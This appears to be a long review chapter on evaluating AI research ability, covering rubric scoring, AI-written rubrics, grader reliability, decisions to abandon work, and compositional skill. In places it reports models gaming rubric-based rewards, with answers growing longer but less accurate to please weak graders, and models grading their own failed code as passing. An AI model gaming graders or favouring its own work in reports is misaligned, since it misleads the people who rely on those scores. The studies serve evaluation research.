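Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give a common formula for the score. If $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 when the grader finds that the item applies and 0 when it doesn't, then

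$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The positive weights here add up to 17. A plan that meets only the first two items scores 10/17, or 59%. A plan that meets every positive item except the lottery scores 12/17, or 71%, although without a lottery the hospital can't tell whether the calls made the difference.

Several small strengths can therefore outweigh a fatal flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI systems grade legal answers, describes a case from a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. An AI grader gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. One remedy is to require the most important items for passing instead of awarding points for them.

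Experts write rubrics slowly, so researchers increasingly have AI models do it. There are four ways to score the result:

1. Compare its items with those in an expert's rubric.
2. See whether it ranks work known to be better above work known to be worse.
3. See whether different graders who use it reach the same verdicts.
4. Train a model to score well on it, then see whether the model improves by an independent measure.

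### Overlap with an expert's rubric

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, measure overlap by finding the closest AI-written item for each of the expert's $m$ items. If $s(c_i, \hat c_j)$ is the similarity between expert item $c_i$ and AI item $\hat c_j$, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, s(c_i, \hat c_j)$$

Precision is the same calculation run from the AI's items to the expert's, and it falls when the AI adds items the expert didn't have. Qwen3-14B, a small model, matched physicians' rubrics poorly when given only the medical question. It did better after seeing physicians' rubrics for similar questions.

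*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics generated by five methods with human rubrics for the same tasks. The methods recovered 26–54% of the human items, and 54–76% of their own items matched nothing in the human rubric. Length explains many of these unmatched items, which Zhang and colleagues call hallucinations. Most human rubrics had four to six items, while the method with the best recall wrote 14.6 on average. If each human item had exactly one counterpart, at least 59% of that method's items would still be unmatched. An extra item can also be sensible, and two experts working separately would not write the same list.

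Some of the omissions were serious, though. In two cases, the model writing the rubric failed to identify the problem as badly posed. One user asked for code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The AI-written rubric called for particular software libraries, and so favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the AI-written one rewarded correct arithmetic on an invented rate.

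Two rubrics can also be worded differently and still give high scores to the same work. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore had an AI grader score answers from eight models with both an AI-written and an expert rubric, and compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.36 when the AI-written rubric was a single draft by GPT-5.1. It rose to 0.43 after their method had chosen the best of five drafts, added missing items and removed misleading ones, twice over. The method removes an item if a weak model's answers meet it clearly more often than a strong model's. This check takes little effort, but it assumes that the stronger model's usual behavior is better.

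### Ranking better work above worse

RubricBench also has 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. AI judges picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

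The models could apply a good rubric but not write one. Sampling more AI-written rubrics left Gemini 3 Flash at about 57%, while just two items from the human rubric raised it to 75%.

The size of the gap partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for worse answers that were longer, better formatted or more confident, and for cases where AI judges reasoned badly. Models would probably do better on ordinary pairs. The models tested are also about a year old.

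Scoring a rubric this way requires pairs whose order is known without the rubric, and that order may depend on something superficial. The most thorough experiment of this kind, which tested expert rubrics, had this problem.

### JudgmentBench: lawyers with and without rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey's private collection, such as outlining a reply brief or preparing a checklist for a share purchase. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. Claude Opus 4.6 did every task at three levels, with instructions asking for "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. These instructions set the intended order of the answers, so it didn't depend on either grading method.

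The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels and either scored them with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order, single lawyer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
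| Rank correlation, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences distinguished good work from bad more accurately, and took less than half the time. Pooling the lawyers' judgments makes the difference look larger than it is for one lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. This is close to the actual result, in which the pooled preferences ordered 91% of pairs correctly.

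But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had Opus 4.6 write new versions of the lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of them before and won only 43.7% now. Suppose that $Q$ is the advantage from quality, that $L$ is the advantage from length, and that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

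$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Then $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the preference for excellent answers. At equal length, excellent answers would win 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lawyers didn't score the new versions with rubrics. The longer versions may also have contained better analysis, which would justify the lawyers' preference for them.

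On about three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, the better and worse answers received the same score. Many rubric items tested whether an answer covered a point, which an intermediate answer can do as well as an excellent one. Rubrics written to detect depth might have separated the answers better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

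AI judges showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 put 89.0% of pairs in the intended order by preference and 46.5% by rubric. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 99.3%, so the 89.0% doesn't show that Claude judges legal work better than the lawyers.

Preferences also have a practical drawback. The hospital can learn from them which of two plans the experts like better, but not that both plans fail to count deaths.

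### Whether graders agree

Agreement between graders depends on the grader as well as the rubric. When more than one of the lawyers scored the same answer, their agreement was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with the majority verdict of three leading models on medical and scientific answers. GPT-5 matched the majority on about 93% of items, GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and Qwen3-30B on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were too generous.

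Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed cases in which a grader wrongly passed an answer on a rubric item. In a little over a third of them, the item had several parts and the answer met only some. The hospital's item about deaths and returns makes this mistake easy, because a hurried grader could pass a plan that counts only returns. Splitting the item in two would help, but adding more words may not, since *SoK* reports that AI-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement.

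High agreement is easy to get with trivial items. Every grader would agree on whether a plan has a title.

### Training a model on the rubric

If a rubric captures quality, a model that learns to satisfy it should also improve by other measures. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on AI-written rubrics for 1,204 medical questions, then tested it on 500 others using physician-written rubrics. It scored 20.5% higher than it had before this training. Training on rubrics from the best rival method gave a slightly smaller gain.

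The test's independence is limited because its final measure was another set of rubrics, and long answers that touch on many points tend to do well on any checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AI-written rubrics in medicine and science. Even when a strong model did the grading, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

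The problem was worse with a weak grader. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in medicine, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned points early in training and 65% by the end, as the model being trained increasingly learned what GPT-4o-mini would accept.

### Research plans, and rubrics taken from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to research planning in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. An AI model read 6,872 machine learning papers and extracted from each a research goal and a list of features that a good plan should have. A second model cut each list to ten items. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan against the list, which the model being trained never saw.

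In the final evaluation, 25 human experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 new goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found the trained model's plans sounder and better at meeting the stated requirements. But they more often considered the original model's plans clearer to carry out, and the trained model's plan won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility. Training evidently taught the model more about what to add to a plan than about what to leave out, which is a weakness in scoping.

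The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. But some items seem to describe what the paper did. One item required a trial-and-error method modeled on how humans learn to use tools, where the goal was to improve the instructions that AI models read before using software tools. A good plan that used another method would fail that item. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged that summaries of the papers' own solutions met only 24% of the items, compared with 30% for plans by a trained model with 4 billion parameters. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to vague summaries.

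### Rubrics that grade formulations

The goals in that study were already fixed, but Gharat and Komiyama wrote a rubric for the formulation itself. Their system turns gaps in the literature into problem statements. The rubric's ten criteria, each scored from 0 to 10, include whether the problem is clear, well posed, narrow enough to study and more than a trivial extension, and whether its assumptions and remaining undefined parts are stated. A score of 5 means a plausible idea that lacks important assumptions, scope or definitions, and an 8 means one that is mostly ready for an expert to refine.

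Five AI judges gave 15 formulations from Gharat and Komiyama's system an average of 5.99 for overall quality, and gave 15 ideas from a rival system 5.84. The rival ran on Claude Opus, a much stronger model than the small one behind Gharat and Komiyama's system. But two of the criteria reward links to source papers and a list of ambiguities, which their system prints in dedicated fields. It scored 7.43 and 7.61 on these, against 2.97 and 3.57 for the rival. On the seven other specific criteria, the two systems averaged 6.02 and 6.00. Admitting ambiguities is a merit in a formulation, but the same people chose the rubric and the output format, so the comparison partly tests whether the format matches the rubric.

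The judges also had instructions not to assess novelty or correctness, so a well-stated problem that somebody solved ten years ago could get an 8.

A tester could check such a rubric by planting flaws in a sound formulation, as software developers plant bugs to check their tests. For example, the tester could remove the sentence about deaths at home from the formulation of the hospital's problem and see whether the score for well-posedness falls. If it doesn't, either the rubric doesn't cover a fault that would ruin the study or the grader overlooked it.

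### One model in every role

Suppose a single model writes a plan and a rubric, then grades the plan. If it overlooks patients who die at home, both the plan and the rubric will omit those deaths, and the plan can still score 100%. RubricBench's judges also wrote their own criteria, but other systems had written the answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a baseline in which the judge likewise writes its own criteria, four to seven items based on the prompt alone, and then grades with them.

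Grading one's own work adds a bias even when someone else has written perfect criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass particular tests and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Its verdicts were 97% correct overall, so the bias multiplied a small error rate. The effect was much weaker on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where using a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On medical answers with subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

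Goel and colleagues avoided some of the circularity by taking the criteria from papers, and they used Claude Sonnet 4 as a second grader to monitor training. After about step 120, the model's own grades kept rising but Claude's stopped following them, so they used the version from step 100. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to write, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the rubrics, three models from other companies to apply them, and three human experts to review the scores. Because the experts' job was to assess the grading, they could catch a score that didn't follow from the rubric but were poorly placed to notice that the rubric was missing an item.

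### Items that nobody wrote down

Agreement between graders shows that they apply a rubric consistently, but not that its items are the ones that matter. Expert approval is some evidence that they matter, but the 84% approval in the study of research plans covers only items already on the list, not any that were left out. For RubricBench's human rubrics, a senior reviewer merged two annotators' drafts and kept only the items on which both agreed, so anything that only one of them had thought of could be lost.

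Tkachenko and colleagues search for missing rubric items directly. They generate deliberately bad answers that might pass the current rubric, ask an AI reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric what is wrong with them, and turn its criticisms into new items. This step improved the match with expert rubrics more than any other, from 0.362 to 0.388. The reviewer is still a language model, though, and the step can add items only for faults the reviewer recognizes.

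The hospital's graders could agree perfectly on all six items even though none of them covers whether nurses can reach the patients by phone. To learn which items matter, someone would have to carry out plans with high and low scores and compare the results. Goel and colleagues didn't carry out any of their plans, so even the experts' 70% rests on predictions about which plans would work better.

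## Deciding when to abandon a line of work

Once the hospital's trial is under way, someone has to decide each week, as results come in, whether to continue. Forecasts made before work starts help with the decision to begin. After that, the decision depends on how much a run of failures should count against the project, which can be calculated exactly when the odds are known.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher's approach has a 0.4 probability of being workable. If it is workable, it has a 0.2 probability of succeeding each week. If not, it never succeeds. Each week costs 1, and success is worth 20 and ends the project. Choosing when to give up is an optimal stopping problem.

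Every failed week makes it less likely that the approach is workable. After $n$ failed weeks, the probability is

$$p_n = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8^n}{0.4 \times 0.8^n + 0.6}$$

Another week of work has a $0.2\,p_n$ chance of success, so its expected return is $0.2 \times 20 \times p_n = 4p_n$. This exceeds the week's cost of 1 when $p_n$ is above 0.25.

| Failed weeks | Chance the approach is workable | Expected profit from one more week |
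|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 0.348 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 0.299 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.254 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.214 | −0.14 |

The researcher should therefore stop after the fourth failed week. Looking one week ahead is enough here, because failure can only lower the probability. If the next week of work isn't worthwhile, no later week will be.

A researcher who follows this rule makes an average profit of 1.14. Stopping after three weeks gives almost as much, 1.13, but holding out for ten weeks gives an average loss of 0.64. A tester should therefore penalize a system in proportion to the expected profit it loses, rather than penalize every departure from the ideal week equally.

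The best time to stop also depends on what else the researcher could do. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an economics paper, includes the cost of finding another approach. The higher that cost, the more an existing approach is worth. Suppose the researcher can always find a fresh approach with the same odds of success. It is then best to switch after three failed weeks if finding one costs 1, and after two if it costs 0.3.

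### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If a researcher tried 1,000 such approaches, with no fresh ones to switch to, on average 400 would be workable, and 236 of these would succeed within four weeks. Following the rule, the researcher would rightly drop the other 764, although 164 of them, about one in five, would have succeeded with more time. Rescuing those 164 would mean continuing to work on the 600 hopeless ones too, since nobody can tell the two groups apart.

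The outcome of a single project therefore doesn't show whether the decision was good. A researcher who continues for a fifth week has a 4% chance of success, and those who get lucky may look wiser than those who stopped.

A system can also stop at the wrong time because it misjudges the odds that its approach is workable. If it initially put those odds at 0.6, it would continue for seven weeks under the same rule. Asking for its estimate each week would show whether the error was in the estimate or in how the system used it.

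The odds that a real project will succeed are seldom known. Testers can still check a decision to stop or continue against a known fact if they simulate a problem whose odds they control, set a task they know is impossible, or replay work that someone has already finished.

### Fishing nets

In a fishing game, a player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible, with one kind of animal per net. Each round brings new offers of crab, octopus and fish. Switching to a different animal empties the net, but the offers change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so a player can sometimes do better by starting again. A program can calculate how much better or worse switching would be than staying.

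*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with human data from an earlier study. Its main measure is the calculated advantage of switching at which a player is as likely to switch as to stay. This value is zero for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who leaves too early.

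| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled | Best offer chosen after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too often.

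Qwen persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse offers after switching. Knowing when to leave and knowing where to go next are evidently separate skills, and the number of filled nets depends on both. The models tested are from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models can get stuck in a similar way in search problems with a known maximum. They often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget searching near it. Simple programs that explored first did better.

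### Tasks that cannot be done

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 impossible tasks from possible ones. They had three leading models complete each original task, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. A model then had to say whether to go ahead. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

People checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. The rest could presumably be done another way, so even a perfect judge would be marked wrong for going ahead on up to 6% of tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked for the verdict before any work began, so the test measures the ability to predict feasibility as much as the ability to stop. The error rate is also not enough by itself, because a model that refused every task would score 0%.

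*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents recognized an unsolvable planning task as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of those 32, 13 involved a single task in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. The agents wrongly gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts. Many more mistakes of this second kind would be acceptable if the agents also recognized more unsolvable tasks.

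Training can help a little. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), training raised one model's detection of unsolvable logic puzzles from 36.0% to 47.3%.

In real research, the evidence that a task is impossible usually comes from trying it, so a good researcher wouldn't necessarily stop at once, even though stopping is the right answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) allows for this in a test of coding agents that run into faults, some permanent and some recoverable. It marks when an agent has seen enough evidence that a fault is permanent. Useless attempts after that point count as persisting too long, and giving up before it counts as stopping too early. Abandoning a recoverable fault is also an error.

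### Replaying finished runs

Training an AI model produces a curve of its error or reward over time, and researchers often stop a run when the curve looks bad. When a run has already finished, a tester can show the system being tested the beginning of the curve, ask what to do and check the answer against how the curve actually ended.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 such runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, description and code. They also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, 85 runs in all, and had GPT-5.6 Sol pick one run from each group to continue. On average, the final error of its pick exceeded that of the best run by 1% of the gap between the group's best and worst. This used about two thirds less computing than training every run. To get the same result by keeping the runs that were ahead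 at the 20% mark, they would have had to continue a quarter to a half of them. But on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, following the model's forecasts was no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

Models were much worse at spotting runs that would fail altogether. Excluding a monitor that used the same signal as the labels for many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of failures, with a false alarm rate of one in five healthy runs. If one run in ten fails, that monitor would stop about 4 failing runs and 18 healthy ones out of every hundred runs.

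Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts of AI research agents' progress, measured by the best score an agent had reached so far. For a single agent, no forecaster did better than assuming there would be no more progress. The best score often stays flat for long stretches before rising again, so a plateau doesn't show that an approach is finished. Given several agents' runs on each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one. Several attempts may therefore be a much better basis than one for deciding which problem to drop.

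Replays can also show how many successful runs early stopping would cut short. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to monitor coding runs and recognize those that would fail, then replayed completed runs with the monitor switched on. On 213 SWE-Bench Pro tasks attempted by GPT-5.6 Luna, the main version of the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 24%, but it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

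Whether that is a good trade depends on what other tasks are available. Total spending fell by about 45%, so for each solution lost, the monitor saved roughly 1.6 times the average cost of a solved task. A company that always has more similar tasks can spend the savings on those and solve more in total. A company that needs these particular tasks done should use the monitor only if a solution is worth less than about 1.6 times its average cost.

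On another set of runs, Claude Opus 5 told failing runs from successful ones better than any other monitor, but its fees were so high that using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

A tester can also check how an agent that is gathering information would have done if it had stopped earlier. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) restarts an agent from a chosen point, makes it answer immediately and compares the result with what happened when it continued. The agents often judged their search results useless but rarely stopped because of it.

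### Sunk costs

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. In the worked case, the four weeks already spent can't be recovered whether or not the work continues, so they matter only as evidence about the approach.

The results for language models depend on how researchers test them. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini invest $10 million in one of two company divisions and later divide another $20 million between them. The model gave the division it had first chosen an average of $14.41 million if that division had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model, under any condition.

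The effect appeared when Barkett and colleagues changed the situation. Two copies of o4-mini deciding as equals stuck with the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for twenty years, and it gave the division 69% of the money. But this executive also owned stock options tied to the division and had to pay a child's tuition, so the model may have been playing the character well instead of misjudging the investment.

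These are written scenarios, and a model has probably read many discussions of the sunk-cost fallacy. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead watched what agents did. Each agent had to answer a question about a fictional world by searching a small set of documents. Some began with a record of ten searches along a dead end, and others with a record of the same length about neutral topics. Xiao and Yu then checked whether the agent ever tried the productive direction.

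Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the neutral record. Claude Opus 5's rate was 85% after the dead end, compared with 100% after the neutral record. Qwen3-Next had the largest drop, from 87% to 23.5%. Both records were equally long, so the amount of earlier text can't explain the difference.

Describing the earlier work in the prompt as the agent's own, rather than somebody else's, made no detectable difference. Reluctance to waste effort would presumably be stronger when the effort was one's own, so "sunk cost" may be the wrong name. Perhaps a long record of one kind of search makes another search of the same kind more likely. If so, replacing the full record with a short summary of what has failed might help the agent more than warning it about the sunk-cost fallacy.

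### Leaving too early

A model can also drop a good idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this "underthinking" and finds that most wrong responses contained at least one abandoned line of reasoning that could have led to the right answer. *SmartSwitch* (2025) finds that hasty switching between ideas was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (2026) returns to the point where the model changed course, makes it follow the earlier idea to an answer, and uses the results to train it to persist with promising ideas.

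A single successful continuation doesn't prove that the switch was a mistake, for the same reason that the 164 workable approaches don't discredit the stopping rule. But a tester can restart a model from the same point many times, which is hardly ever possible with a human decision. If 12 of 20 runs that continue succeed, compared with 5 of 20 that switch, staying was probably the better choice, whatever happened the first time.

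In longer research projects, agents sometimes abandon a direction too early and sometimes persist with it too long. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents proposed sensible hypotheses but struggled to find new approaches when experiments refuted them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system whose agents review their last 50 steps to check whether they have been switching direction after only a few failures or endlessly documenting a method that is making no progress. Each agent then writes its own policy for when to change direction.

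### Dropped experiments in TasteVal

In TasteVal, participants could cancel an experiment while it was running. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely dropped an idea midway and typically canceled only because of faulty code. The model put several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually tested one change at a time. That makes the comparison with humans hard to interpret, since canceling an experiment because of one bad run would also discard the good ones.

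The strongest humans' habit of measuring run-to-run variation first also helps in deciding what to drop. If an idea improves the average score by half the standard deviation of that variation, a single run will still score below even a precisely measured baseline 31% of the time. The average of four runs will fall below it 16% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know how large this variation is can't tell whether one bad result is a reason to stop.

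When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down in advance what would make it end an experiment. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes one such rule, in which a program ends a training run if three evaluations in a row are more than 5% worse than those of a reference run at the same stage. If a healthy run had an independent 10% chance of failing each evaluation, it would fail three given evaluations in a row only once in a thousand.

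Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether writing down these conditions improved the results. The longer-thinking version also searched the literature more widely and predicted its results in advance, so any gain may have come from those steps instead.

### Drug projects

Drug companies have the richest human record of abandoned projects, because most drug candidates fail and each one is expensive. AstraZeneca reviewed its failures and drew up a five-part framework for choosing where to invest. *Recent Progress in European Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products and Beyond* lists the parts as the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company later reported that its success rate had risen from 4% to 19%, according to *Six decades of evidence*.

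The rise can't be credited to better stopping alone, because AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, selected patients and assessed safety. A success rate can also rise without more successes. A company that used to start 100 projects and get four drugs would show the same improvement if it started only 21 and still got four. That would save a lot of money, but it would reflect better choices about which projects to start.

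*The endless frontier?* examined more than 50,000 projects across the pharmaceutical industry from 1990 to 2017. In recent years, a smaller share of projects failed at each clinical stage, and companies took less time to identify the ones to discontinue. Deciding faster saves money, but the data can't show whether the decisions were right, because nobody knows how the discontinued drugs would have performed.

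Some organizations say openly that stopping a project doesn't mean the work was poor. A research initiative on infantile spasms, a severe form of epilepsy, closed two of its eight projects partway through. *A team science approach to discover novel targets for infantile spasms (IS)* explains that advisers could close a project that was unlikely to lead to a potential therapy within the agreed time, even if the science was good.

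People can also be poor at adjusting to what their time is worth. In the worked case, doubling the weekly cost raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, so the researcher shouldn't start. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) compared salespeople with an AI agent trained to decide when to end a call. The salespeople relied too much on a few striking phrases, often late in the call, and didn't become selective enough when time was short.

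### Finding out what the dropped projects would have done

When a stopping rule is applied to work in progress, it is hard to tell whether it stopped the right work, because that work is never finished. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model checked each training run every 15 minutes to judge whether it was likely to beat the best one so far. It ended 62.1% of runs early, saving an estimated 40–60% of the computing. But the ended runs have no final scores, so we can't tell how many would have become the new best.

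As with estimates of effort, the remedy is to restart a few dropped approaches at random. In the worked case, suppose a funder picked 100 approaches that researchers had dropped after four weeks and paid for up to five more weeks of each. About 14 would succeed. Those successes would be worth 288, but the extra weeks would cost about 465, so the successes would not show that the researchers had been wrong to stop. The restarts would need around 22 successes to break even.

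The funder could learn more for the same money by restarting projects that were close calls more often than obvious failures. It would then have to weight each restarted project's result by the number of projects it represents, which is ten if the project had a one in ten chance of being picked and two if it had a one in two chance.

Holding the lottery at the moment of the decision is better still, because a few projects then continue without a break. A project that restarts a year later may have lost its staff, or somebody else may have solved the problem. Such a lottery is easy to arrange with AI agents, but drug companies have much less freedom. Safety problems accounted for more than half of the projects that AstraZeneca terminated, and no company could ethically restart a trial at random after finding that the drug harmed patients.

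## Whether skill at the parts adds up to skill at the whole

The hospital needs all five decisions to be sound in the same study, and scores on the separate parts don't determine how often that happens. Suppose an AI system gets each part right 80% of the time. If its failures are independent, it gets all five right $0.8^5$ = 33% of the time. If they always coincide, it gets all five right 80% of the time. If no two parts ever fail on the same problem, each part fails on a different fifth of the problems, so the system never gets all five right.

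Failures on different parts usually coincide to some extent, because some problems are harder than others. If a system gets each part right 95% of the time on three quarters of the problems and 35% of the time on the rest, it averages 80% on each part but gets all five right 58% of the time. A tester therefore has to test every part on the same problems and record which parts fail together.

The calculation also assumes that a system does each part as well in combination as alone. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic, such as how many square metres of floor to mop in a home with a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom. On average, the models got both steps right separately on 80% of questions, but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. People did about equally well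 either way (79% and 83%). The models are now old, but *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on separate scores. Without further assumptions, even perfect accuracy on single skills can't rule out failure on a task that combines them.

How a model combines its skills also matters. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models applied pairs of separately trained skills to strings of digits. They succeeded 88–100% of the time when they used the skills in two successive calls, but 1–6% of the time when they had to use both in a single call.

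### Right answers from wrong formulations

Testers can compare formulating with solving by setting mathematics problems in stories. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems as stories, drawing on MATH-500, a standard test set, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a harder American school competition. Some stories state every condition directly, while others leave a few to be worked out, for example by mentioning 300 possible pairs of indicator lights instead of 25 lights.

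A model solved each story in one run. In a separate run, it wrote out only the underlying mathematical problem, and another model judged whether this matched the original. If $F$ means that the formulation was correct and $R$ that the answer was, the two measures are

$$\text{necessity} = P(F \mid R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(R \mid F)$$

Necessity is the share of correctly answered problems that the model also formulated correctly, and sufficiency is the share of correctly formulated problems that it also answered correctly.

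| Model | Problems | Formulated correctly | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 57.4% | 69.2% | 52.2% |
| | AIME 2024 | 37.9% | 76.4% | 6.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 40.4% | 29.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 89.3% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| | AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 77.2% | 63.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 65.8% | 81.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | MATH-500 | 90.5% | 94.5% | 86.9% |
| | AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
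| | AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Models formulated the harder problems less accurately. The larger models improved most on sufficiency, which means they got better at solving a problem once they understood it.

Cao and colleagues call correct formulation a prerequisite for a correct answer, but their figures support a weaker claim. Their necessity score is the share of correct answers that came with a correct formulation. If formulating and answering were unrelated, this score would equal the share of all problems formulated correctly, and for GPT-5 it is only a few points higher. On the 60 stories based on AIME 2025, the percentages work out to 44 correct formulations, 35 of which went with a correct answer. GPT-5 also correctly answered 9 of the 16 problems it had formulated wrongly.

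The formulation and the answer came from separate runs, so GPT-5 may have formulated the problem in a story correctly while solving it but incorrectly when asked only to restate it. The judging model also made some mistakes. For both reasons, the score for formulation alone is an imperfect measure of how well GPT-5 formulates problems while solving them.

Supplying the correct formulation gives clearer evidence. GPT-5 solved 90% of the AIME 2025 problems in their original form and 73% when they were rewritten as stories, so having the correct formulation raised its score by about 17 percentage points. Part of that gain could be because GPT-5 had seen the published originals in training.

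### Building a theory in four sessions

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests a longer chain of skills. It gave three models everyday descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics. In the first world, a steady push gives a steady speed and motion stops when the push does. The second follows Aristotle, so heavier things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

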